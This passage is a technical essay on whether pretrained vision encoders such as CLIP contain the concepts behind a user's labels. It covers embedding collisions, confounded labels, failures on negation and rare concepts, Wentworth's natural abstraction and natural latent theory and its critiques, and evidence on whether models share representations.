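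Pictures also differ in ways unrelated to the concept, and this variation acts as noise. Suppose the embeddings of pictures with the concept are scattered around one point, and those of pictures without it around another point a distance *d* away. If the scatter is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction and the two groups are equally common, even the best classifier has an error rate of Φ(−*d*/(2σ)), where Φ here is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

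| Distance between the groups | Lowest possible error rate | Chance that this classifier fits 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 2.3% | 63% |
| 2σ | 16% | 3% |
| σ | 31% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% |

If the intended concept has a distance of 2σ and its rival has 4σ, a program that requires a perfect fit will usually reject the intended concept and keep the rival. More labels help find the best classifier but can't reduce its error rate.

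### How ambiguous labels hide a gap

Suppose a user sorts photographs of dogs by the direction they face, and the embedding carries no information about direction. In 768 dimensions, some head will always fit 20 labels anyway. But if nothing else in the pictures correlates with direction, the head will be right about half the time on new pictures, and the user will notice.

Suppose all the left-facing dogs are on a beach and all the right-facing ones are in a park. A head that detects beaches fits every label and does well on held-out pictures from the same collection, so "beach" is the program's only candidate.

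| Is the intended concept represented? | Does a represented rival fit too? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One candidate, which is correct |
| Yes | Yes | Two candidates, and the program asks the user |
| No | No | Poor results on new pictures, which the user notices |
| No | Yes | One candidate, which is wrong, and no warning |

Ambiguous labels therefore hide the model's gaps. In ZendoWorld, the oracle agent could not express one rule, but the game answered each wrong guess with a counterexample. A user with a confounded collection gets no counterexamples. If direction and background were unrelated in a more varied collection, labels for five random pictures from it would expose the beach detector about 97% of the time.

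Fixed test sets can also hide gaps. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested vision-language models on classic visual illusions and on altered versions of them. Many models gave the same answer after the alteration had made it wrong. The altered pictures showed that high accuracy on the familiar ones often came from memory or habits of language.

### Pictures that CLIP embeds alike

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. The two pictures in such a pair probably differ visibly in a way that has little effect on CLIP's embedding. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and called the benchmark MMVP.

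People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both questions about it correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that level, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points behind people. The comparison slightly favours people because their score counts single questions, but they must have got at least 91% of the pairs right.

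A second version of the benchmark tests CLIP-type models directly. The model has to match two pictures with two descriptions, and there are 15 pairs for each of nine visual patterns. The table compares an original CLIP model with the best result for each pattern among ten CLIP-type models.

| Pattern | Original CLIP | Best of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% |
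| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| Structure | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Counting | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Position and relations | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Orientation | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Presence of a feature | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Text in the picture | 6.7% | 26.7% |

One of the ten models had more than ten times as many parameters as the original. The researchers concluded that scale helped with only the first two patterns in the table. But a score of 40% for counting means six pairs out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the scores for individual patterns for this reason. In its own tests, two original CLIP models averaged 12.6% and 17.8%, and a version with further training on captions averaged 17.0%. The best of the ten earlier models had already averaged 39.3%, so new encoders have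 narrowed the gap more than this kind of extra training has.

The embeddings may still contain the information despite these results. A head could separate two pictures whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.95, but the benchmark never trains one. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) did train heads, using 83 pictures for which one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, gave nearly the same answers after the image was changed. Linear classifiers on frozen image features could detect the change, and a non-linear classifier was at most 0.02 better. Detecting that a picture has changed is easier than working out which way a dog is facing, but the experiment shows that a model's answers can fail to reflect information that a head could use.

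*STATUS Bench* (2025) found a similar result in questions about the state of objects. A vision-language model often gave the same answer for both pictures in a pair. Accuracy rose to 73.8% when the researchers instead assigned the answer "A" to whichever picture had the higher probability of "A", so most of the information was still present at the model's last layer.

Failed heads are harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained classifiers on features from 14 frozen encoders and cautions that a poor score doesn't show that the information is absent. The classifiers used the average of each picture's patch features. Swapping the features on the left with those on the right would leave this average unchanged, so averaging can create a collision that the full set of patch features doesn't have.

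### Word order and negation

A model's text encoder can miss distinctions that its image encoder captures. If a text encoder simply added up word vectors, "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" would have the same embedding. Any picture would then score the same against both descriptions, even if pictures of the two scenes had very different embeddings. CLIP isn't quite that simple, but *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) notes that CLIP often attaches attributes to the wrong object and misreads spatial relations.

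*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that no space in which cosine similarity measures how well a text matches a picture can have all the properties that common tasks need. Its remedy keeps the pretrained CLIP but compares each word with each patch of the picture, so part of the problem is compressing everything into one similarity score. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) gives an example of how much comparing pictures with text can lose. The margin between "dog" and "seaplane" was 0.13 when CLIP compared pictures with text and 0.29 when it compared pictures with other pictures.

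The difference is clearest for negation. If a head (*w*, *b*) detects tanks, then (−*w*, −*b*) detects their absence, so a linear inventory that includes "tank" also includes "no tank". If the program instead scores pictures against the words "no tank", the scores depend on how the text encoder represents the word "no".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tests how models handle negation using NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples. In one task, a model picks the correct description of a picture from four options, such as "a person but no fork". The five CLIP models in the main comparison mostly scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. (An appendix gives 16% for what appears to be the same model and dataset, without explaining the difference.) On one set of pictures, CLIP got 82% of the questions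 right when the correct description was affirmative and 3% when it was negative. Its embeddings of sentences with and without "not" largely overlapped. Increasing the model's size from 86 million to 632 million parameters didn't help.

The problem also affects medical models. Alhamoud and colleagues tested models on chest X-rays that showed lung opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The models chose between lung opacity and another condition in the control task, and between "shows lung opacity" and "does not show lung opacity" in the negation task. BioMedCLIP, a model for biomedical images, was 15.8% less accurate on the negation task, and CONCH was 33.2% less accurate. CONCH is designed for microscope images of tissue, so its result is weaker evidence about X-rays. A radiologist who sorted scans into "opacity" and "no opacity" could still train a good head on such a model, but a program that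 used the model to score descriptions of the labels might reject the right one.

This gap has narrowed but not closed. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of captions that mention absent objects, including sets of four descriptions with only one correct. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice task rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. LLaVA, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model, also did much better than the CLIP models, which suggests that the image features were not the main obstacle. However, *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions and found large drops in performance when the questions contained negation. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose. In early 2026, *Bi-MCQ* still described the problem as unresolved and attributed it partly to how models compare pictures with text, not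 just to a shortage of examples with negation.

### Rare concepts

How well a model handles a concept depends heavily on how often the concept appeared in its training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of image recognition, retrieval and generation. They searched five pretraining datasets for each concept, counting an example only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image tagger found it in the picture. For CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this count *f*:

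accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f*.

Each tenfold increase in examples of a concept adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If that number were 10, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many examples. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The relationship held when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, and when they used models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions.

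They then collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 rarest concepts, such as eggnog and worm snakes. Forty CLIP models did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap seemed to be narrowing for the most capable models, since each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

The tests gave the models the names of the concepts, so a model could score low on "wormsnake" because it hadn't linked the word to the right pictures, even if its image embeddings separate wormsnakes from other snakes. In that case, a head trained on examples might still recognize them. The study also probably understates the problem for specialists, because every concept on its list came from an existing test. It would have missed a distinction that matters to one profession but appears in no public dataset.

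### Concepts that are present but unnamed or outranked

Some distinctions are in the embedding but not in the vocabulary that a program uses to describe it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) built a concept bottleneck model with a fixed list of named concepts. The model correctly recognised 36.3% of birds from species it had not been trained on, compared with 62.3% for the CLIP model it was built on. The researchers suspect that the list lacks some of the attributes that distinguish birds. If so, a user who sorted birds by one of the missing attributes could find a good head but not a good description.

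A concept with a name can still rank too low to reach the user. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the largest or most striking object often dominates a picture's embedding. Suppose a picture of a bright tank is at (5, 1) and one of a dark tank is at (5, −1), where the first coordinate stands for the tank and the second for brightness. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, so a method that groups similar pictures would put them together. To separate them, the study subtracts the average embedding of the object's class. If the average tank is at (5, 0), this leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. After regrouping, a vision-language model describes what the pictures in each group have in common.

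If the labelled set is confounded, the average has to come from other pictures. When all the labelled tanks are bright, their average is (5, 1), and subtracting it from a labelled tank removes the brightness as well as the tank. Subtracting the average of a wider collection of tanks would leave the brightness visible.

### Checking concept labels against people's

A vision-language model can misapply a concept that is on the list. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared concept labels from three models with human annotations. The table gives precision, the share of a model's labels that people agreed with, and recall, the share of people's labels that the model reproduced.

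| Model | Computer-generated shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The worst results were for simple colours and shapes, which all three models must have encountered often in training. Debole and colleagues suspect that the pictures' artificial style caused this. A model that recognises a concept well in photographs can therefore do badly on the same concept in a user's diagrams. Some face concepts, such as "big lips", are matters of opinion, so disagreement about them isn't always a model error. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers expect larger ones to do better.

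The study also contains good evidence of the hiding effect. Debole and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the gender of celebrities from 39 other concepts. Three established methods that learn the concepts from a vision-language model scored 97–99% on gender, slightly above the 95% of a classifier trained on human concept labels. But they scored only 0.32 to 0.41 on the concepts themselves, against 0.75 with human labels. Guessing would normally give 0.5 on this measure, so the scale is unclear and only the comparison is informative. The learned concepts carried other information that helped to predict gender, so someone who checked only the final answers would have wrongly concluded that the concepts were fine.

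*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP often misapplied expert-defined concepts for birds and other animals, even when it classified the animals well. Training with a few expert labels for each concept raised concept accuracy by about 30 points but classification accuracy by only about 4, so good classification had been little evidence that the concepts were accurate.

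### Asking the user or retraining the encoder

Those expert labels suggest a remedy, because the user knows the intended concept even when the model doesn't supply it. A program could ask the user for a description and a few examples that break any obvious correlation, such as a left-facing dog in a park. If a head can then distinguish the concept from its opposite in further pictures, the program can add the concept to its inventory. If it can't, the user at least learns about the gap. This method can supply a missing name, but it can't fix a collision, because the collision argument applies to the new examples too.

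Fine-tuning can repair a collision because it changes φ, but it needs data that show the missing distinction, and the user's confounded pictures don't show it. If "beach" already fits every label, training is unlikely to produce a feature for the direction a dog is facing.

Retraining can also remove information. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared SigLIP, an image encoder similar to CLIP, with a version fine-tuned as part of a vision-language model. The original did better on all six tests of visual information. A program should therefore keep the old embedding in its inventory when it adds the retrained one, so that it can search both.

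### Combining encoders

If a program concatenates two embeddings, as (φ(*x*), ψ(*x*)), two inputs get the same combined embedding only if both encoders map them to the same vector, so adding an encoder this way never loses a distinction. Summing the two vectors can lose distinctions, because differences can cancel out.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* combined CLIP and DINOv2 features as the image input to LLaVA. With CLIP alone, LLaVA scored 5.5% on the paired questions. A weighted sum with 75% DINOv2 features raised this to 18.7%, but LLaVA's score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating features from the two encoders gave 16.7% without that drop. With the newer LLaVA-1.5, the score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%. The benchmark also favours DINOv2 by design, since it consists of pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't. A search for the opposite kind of pair would presumably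 find weaknesses in DINOv2.

More features also mean more heads that fit a small labelled set. In *When More Foundation Models Means Less*, Liu and Jiang (2026) split a classifier's error into the lowest error its features allow and the extra error from learning with limited data. A new encoder helps only if it lowers the first by more than it raises the second. They tested this by adding frozen encoders one at a time and training on ten labelled pictures per class.

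| Encoders | Everyday objects | Pets | Textures | Country of a photo | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | 85.0% | 64.4% | 13.5% | 61.2% |
| CLIP and DINOv2 | 80.1% | 92.9% | 72.7% | 9.9% | 51.5% |
| Those two and ConvNeXt | 80.4% | 93.8% | 73.5% | 9.9% | 52.7% |
| All six | 79.9% | 93.5% | 74.2% | 9.6% | 52.6% |

DINOv2 helped a lot with objects, pets and textures but made the other two tasks harder. With the full training set, the traffic sign task scored highest with five encoders (86.6%), which is consistent with the harm coming from too few labels. For a user with 20 labels, searching each encoder separately and merging the lists may work better than training heads on all the features together.

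The benefit of using several encoders depends on whether they miss different concepts. If two encoders each miss 10% of the concepts people use, and their misses are independent, only 1% of concepts are missed by both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.7, both miss 7.3%, so the second encoder adds little.

Encoders trained on captioned pictures from the web probably represent many of the same concepts poorly. Udandarao and colleagues compared concept frequencies in four datasets of such pictures, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million examples and whose creators had filtered them differently. The correlations were between 0.63 and 0.97, so a concept that is rare in one dataset is usually rare in the others. The study correlated frequencies rather than failures, but frequency is a good predictor of failure. The CLIP-type models in *Eyes Wide Shut?* also had different training data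 and still shared many weaknesses, and vision-language models that used CLIP's image encoder did badly on much the same patterns as CLIP.

Encoders trained by different methods seem to complement each other better. DINOv2 separates pictures to which CLIP gives similar embeddings, while CLIP has a feature for Brazil that DINOv2 apparently lacks. But different training methods can't supply a concept that hardly appears in any of the data, such as a sign of disease that only a few specialists photograph. Several encoders could then yield the same incomplete list of candidates, so a match between their lists would be weak evidence that the list is complete.

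## Natural abstractions as a condition for a sufficient inventory

Several encoders may produce the same candidate concepts because they share the same gaps, or because the concepts follow real divisions in the world that any capable learner would find. Alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the second idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, a pretrained model's concepts are not just an accident of its training data, and they should include most of the concepts people use.

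*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, everything relevant to things far away can be captured in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these same summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

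Any of these claims could be true without the others. The world could have compact summaries that people mostly ignore, or networks could share concepts with one another but not with people. To list what a person's labels might mean, a program needs a model that has the particular concept behind those labels.

The case for abstractability comes mainly from physics. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so a learner has little else worth remembering for making predictions. In an early test on randomly wired networks of variables, Wentworth also found that two distant regions of 110 variables shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. This supports abstractability in an artificial setting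 but can't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

Language provides indirect evidence for shared concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. This shows that people start with a limited stock of concepts, but not that a network starts with the same stock.

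It is also unclear which learners the hypothesis covers. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, summarises it as a claim about "a wide variety of cognitive systems". A defender can therefore always treat a network that lacks a human concept as an exception.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

Wentworth and David Lorell have since replaced the idea of relevance at a distance with a more exact definition. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. A latent variable Λ is natural for two observed parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions.

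Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)
Redundancy: *H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε

Mediation means that the two parts are independent once Λ is known, so Λ must include everything they have in common. *H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after observing *X*₁. Redundancy therefore means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ can't include details found in only one of them. Exact naturality requires ε to be zero, while approximate naturality allows a small error in either condition.

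Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 100% heads equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because one batch gives no further information about the other once the bias is known. It nearly meets the redundancy condition, because either batch gives a good estimate of it. With three flips per batch, mediation still holds, but redundancy fails badly because neither batch is large enough to give a good estimate.

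| | Batches of 1,000 flips | Batches of three flips |
|---|---|---|
| Example of one batch | 600 heads | two heads |
| 95% range for the bias after that batch | 57% to 63% | 19% to 93% |
| Chance that both batches have the same majority | about 98% | 74% |
| Uncertainty about one batch's majority after observing the other batch | 0.058 bits | 0.77 bits |

The figure of 0.058 bits is from Wentworth and Lorell and measures uncertainty about the majority result, not about the bias itself. They use this coarser quantity to get a number in bits because no finite batch reveals the bias to unlimited precision. Complete ignorance about the majority would be 1 bit, so three flips remove less than a quarter of the uncertainty.

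No other latent works for batches of three flips. Any pair of results is possible, including three heads in one batch and three tails in the other. A quantity that both batches always reveal would therefore have to be a constant, with the same value for every result. A constant would leave the batches dependent, since three heads in the first raise the probability of heads on the next flip from 50% to 80%. The same argument rules out an exact natural latent for batches of 1,000, but there the bias is a very good approximation. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the theory, makes a similar point about two single flips, which contain too little data to identify the bias.

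A summary that is too precise can also fail. Suppose Λ is the exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips, say 1,200. If the first batch has 590 heads, the second must have 610, so given Λ, the count in one batch determines the count in the other. The total carries almost the same information as the bias, but its last few digits violate the mediation condition.

### What the 2025 theorem proves

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same observations. It assumes that they divide those observations into the same two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, that their models assign the same probability to every combination of the two, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

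One half of the proof shows that naturality is enough. If Alice's latent is redundant, she can calculate it from *X*₁ or from *X*₂ and get the same answer. Once Bob's latent is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two calculations are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

The other half shows that no weaker condition would be enough. Bob could choose *X*₁ as his latent, since the two parts are trivially independent once *X*₁ is known. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, her latent must be a function of *X*₁ alone. Bob could also choose *X*₂, so her latent must also be a function of *X*₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

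The theorem also holds approximately. When one latent mediates and another is redundant, the first determines the second to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the coin example the mediation error is zero, so the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem is an advance because it gives a checkable condition under which a concept must carry over to a model that uses different concepts. But it is hard to apply to a pretrained network, because it assumes that Bob's model makes exactly the same predictions about the two parts as Alice's, and a network and a person will rarely agree so closely. The theorem's tolerance for error doesn't extend to this assumption.

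Bob's latent also has to mediate, so the theorem doesn't cover the worst kind of blind spot. Suppose *X*₁ is the half of a photograph that shows a dog's head and *X*₂ is the half that shows its tail. Each half reveals which way the dog is facing. An embedding with no information about direction lacks the concept of facing left. But the halves are still correlated once that embedding is known, so it doesn't mediate between them and the theorem doesn't apply.

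Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's latent, which is a weak guarantee. Bob's latent can be *X*₁ itself, so a model that merely stored half of every photograph would satisfy the theorem. Alice's concept could in principle be recovered from that model, but the model might have no feature for it, and a linear head might be unable to compute it.

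The theorem also doesn't describe training. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often learn natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the parts. They expect this on intuitive grounds and don't prove it. Finding out whether actual networks share people's concepts requires measurement.

### From the hypothesis to coverage

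Anyone who relies on the hypothesis to trust a list of candidates needs four premises.

1. The intended concept is natural.
2. The pretrained model has learned it.
3. The method that lists candidates can reach it.
4. The program can safely ignore unnatural rivals.

If all four premises hold, the list contains the intended concept and is short enough to use. Human-compatibility supports the first premise and convergence supports the second. The third depends on the method, since a linear head can't compute "the word matches the face" even when the embedding determines the answer. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can leave out something its underlying model represents. The fourth premise depends on the first, because a program that discards unnatural concepts will discard the right one if the user meant an unnatural one.

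The coin also differs from the concepts in a labelled set, because its bias is a quantity, whereas "tree" is a rule for sorting things. Wentworth handles categories by comparing large random groups of their members. Someone could learn much the same general properties of dogs from either of two groups of a thousand dogs, and those properties are what the groups have in common. One objection is that nobody can assemble a group of dogs without already having the concept. Wentworth answers that clustering algorithms avoid the same circularity by solving for the groups and their properties together. This is a fair answer, although the result can depend on which properties the algorithm measures.

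The premises hold much better for some concepts than for others. The last example in the table assumes a law that defines a heavy vehicle as one with a permitted weight above 3.5 tonnes, and the user's inputs are photographs.

| Intended concept | Natural? | Learned by the model? | Reachable from a photograph? | Safe to ignore unnatural rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Largely | Very probably | Usually | Yes |
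| Weed | Partly | As gardeners' typical view | Only with enough context | Not for unusual gardeners |
| Consent | Disputed | Probably, from text | Rarely | Risky |
| Heavy vehicle, by law | Not by appearance | Perhaps as a rule in words | Only through clues such as signs | No |

The concept "tree" is the best case. Trees have many properties in common, such as wood, leaves and roots, and someone who has studied a few thousand can predict a lot about the next one. Wentworth believes that natural concepts are roughly discrete, so no other natural concept is only slightly different from "tree". If he is right, a short list could replace the continuous range of linear heads. But a forester who counts only plants over five metres tall has chosen a boundary that doesn't follow from the properties trees share. And if every tree in the labelled set is a fir, "fir" and "tree" are both natural concepts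 that fit the labels.

Whether a plant is a weed depends on what somebody wants. A dandelion is a weed in a lawn and a crop in a salad bed, so a close-up of the plant can't show which it is. Two large random groups of weeds share some traits, such as fast growth, but many plants that gardeners buy have those traits too. A model can learn which plants people usually remove, but if one gardener likes clover in the lawn and another pulls it up, the model's typical "weed" will be wrong for at least one of them.

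"Consent" is harder still, because it concerns what someone understood and agreed to. A photograph of a person signing a form looks the same whether or not anyone pressured them. A language model has been trained on many discussions of consent, so it has probably learned the concept, or more likely several related ones. Some require an explicit statement, some allow silence, and some require that the person had a real alternative. If there are no clear boundaries between these concepts, it is doubtful that the claim that natural concepts are discrete holds for consent. Wentworth has expressed more confidence that the things people care about are natural than that human values are.

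The legal category fails the first premise outright, at least when the law is new. A van with a limit of 3.4 tonnes and one with a limit of 3.6 can look identical, and moving the legal threshold to 3.4 would hardly change the general properties of either group. If a user sorts photographs by the legal rule, a program that searches only for natural concepts will probably propose "lorry", which would fit most of the labels, and treat the rest as the user's mistakes.

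### Interests and institutions as part of the world

A defender can reply that this defines "the world" too narrowly, since gardeners, courts and vehicle manufacturers are as much a part of a model's environment as trees are. Wentworth has agreed that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural when influential people act on it, because the concept then helps to predict what happens elsewhere.

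Once the vehicle law is in force, for example, drivers of heavier vehicles may need a different licence, and road signs may keep them off certain bridges. Manufacturers may build many vans with a weight limit of exactly 3.5 tonnes and few with a limit just above it. The legal line would fall at a real gap in the range of vehicles, and a model trained on enough photographs and text could learn where the line is. "Weed" leaves similar traces in gardening books and on bottles of weedkiller.

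Wentworth also thinks that people's interests affect which natural concepts they use, but not which ones are available. People who never see snow have no use for the concept, but they can learn it quickly once it snows. This account fits "snow" better than "weed", because a gardener's preferences help determine which plants count as weeds.

The reply works well for institutions that are old, widespread and well documented, but less well for a concept that one user has just invented. If a warehouse manager decides this morning that parcels over 2.3 kilograms need a red sticker, the rule won't appear in any training data. A language model could still write "heavier than 2.3 kilograms", because language can combine familiar parts into a new rule, even when the whole rule isn't natural. But the model would have to include weight among its candidate features, and the labelled parcels would have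 to narrow down the threshold.

### The 2023 critique

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's research programme in 2023. They found the broad idea plausible but thought its support came mostly from examples and intuition. They also thought readers could easily mistake the theorems for evidence about the world. The theorems did not show, for example, that the relevant summaries have few dimensions. Wentworth largely accepted this and said he had claimed too much.

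Their objection about representation matters most for listing candidates. The theorems cover how much information a summary contains, but not how hard that information is to extract. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If *f* is such a function and loses no information, then *f*(*x*) contains all the information in *x*, but nobody can practically use it to find *x*. Two learners could therefore have "the same" concept with no practical way to translate between their versions of it. Wentworth agreed completely and said that he was working on the problem. The 2025 theorem also concerns only information, so the objection still applies.

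They also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are either both at +1 or both at −1, with equal probability. Each position determines the other, so the positions share one bit of information. The particles' midpoint, which is +1 or −1, and the distance between them, which is always zero, describe the system just as completely, but these two variables share no information because the distance never varies.

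Wentworth answered that physics provides a preferred division, because things interact locally and nobody's senses mix distant patches of space. Jenner was not convinced, because physicists often find the midpoint description reasonable. The 2025 theorem explicitly assumes that both agents use the same two parts, but it doesn't explain how they would come to agree on them.

The choice of parts matters in practice for pretrained models. CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions, so we could take *X*₁ to be the picture and *X*₂ its caption. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so a natural latent for this pair would leave direction out, even though it can be recovered from the dog's head alone or its tail alone. This would help explain why CLIP is poor at orientation, and it suggests that what is natural for one training method may not be natural for another.

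Another of their criticisms is that the earlier theorems described what remains relevant at infinite distance, whereas useful concepts apply at ordinary distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters across a room but not in another galaxy. The 2025 paper largely resolves this by dealing with two finite parts and giving error bounds in bits.

The critics also worried that nearly two years had passed without a major experiment, although the theory was originally meant to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he was trying to find the right definitions quickly and ran experiments when they would help. This is a reasonable way to choose one's own research, but it gives other people little evidence that a particular model's inventory is complete.

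### Two natural meanings

Suppose the hypothesis is fully true and a pretrained model contains every natural concept in a form that a program can search. The labels on Aligned AI's pictures would still be ambiguous, because "tank" and "bright" are both natural concepts.

Two photographs of the same tank on different days both show the tank, but the light may differ. Two photographs of different places under the same sky both show how bright it is, even if only one contains a tank. A learner with enough photographs of both kinds has good reason to learn the concepts of tank and brightness, neither of which is artificial like grue.

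If two photographs of one scene, taken a second apart, have only the tank and the brightness in common, their natural latent is the pair of answers to "is there a tank?" and "is it bright?". "Tank" alone would not be enough, because the pictures' brightness would still be correlated. The four rules that fit the labels ("tank", "bright" and their two combinations) are all functions of this natural latent, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. The claim that natural concepts are discrete might eliminate the two combinations, but would leave both "tank" and "bright".

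The same problem arises when people label a chatbot's answers as good or bad. "Good" and "looks good to the person judging" could both be natural abstractions, and they would agree on nearly every labelled answer.

The hypothesis would still make the ambiguity easier to detect. A limited list of natural concepts would produce few accidental matches with 20 labels, so nearly all the candidates that fit the labels would be concepts that occur together in the user's collection. These are the candidates worth asking about, and the user would still have to say which one they meant.

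## How far models and people share concepts

Wentworth claims that different learners arrive at similar summaries of the world, and that people use the same summaries. Researchers have tested the first claim by comparing models with one another, and the second by comparing models with people's judgements of similarity. Most of these tests measure how similar two sets of embeddings are on average, which is easier than determining whether a model has a particular concept.

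### Neighbours in two models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Two models' embeddings usually can't be compared number by number, because they have different lengths and unrelated coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model places close together.

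One test for comparing a vision model with a language model uses 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the test takes the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision model and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the share of those ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions, averaged over all the pictures. Models with identical neighbours score 1, and unrelated models score about 0.01.

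Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

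They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. In their idealised world, the similarity it learns between observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ].

If 10% of observations are of tanks, 10% are of mud, and 2% of neighbouring pairs are a tank followed by mud, that pair occurs twice as often as it would by chance, and the logarithm of this ratio is 0.69. A model trained on pictures and one trained on text would both learn this value, provided that pictures and text each preserve everything about the scene. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't. The probabilities also describe only the scenes in the training data, so if tanks appeared there only in sunshine, both models would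 learn the same misleading link between tanks and sunshine. The argument therefore predicts that models with equivalent data will agree, whether or not the data represent the world well.

### What survives closer measurement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when the models' embeddings are unrelated. Longer embeddings make chance correlations more likely. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and this tends to be higher by chance for deeper models because they have more pairs to compare.

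The correction shuffles the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recalculates the score each time. If τ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, a score *s* becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a τ of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.07.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a widely used measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The models increasingly agreed about which pictures were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global similarity is hard to interpret.

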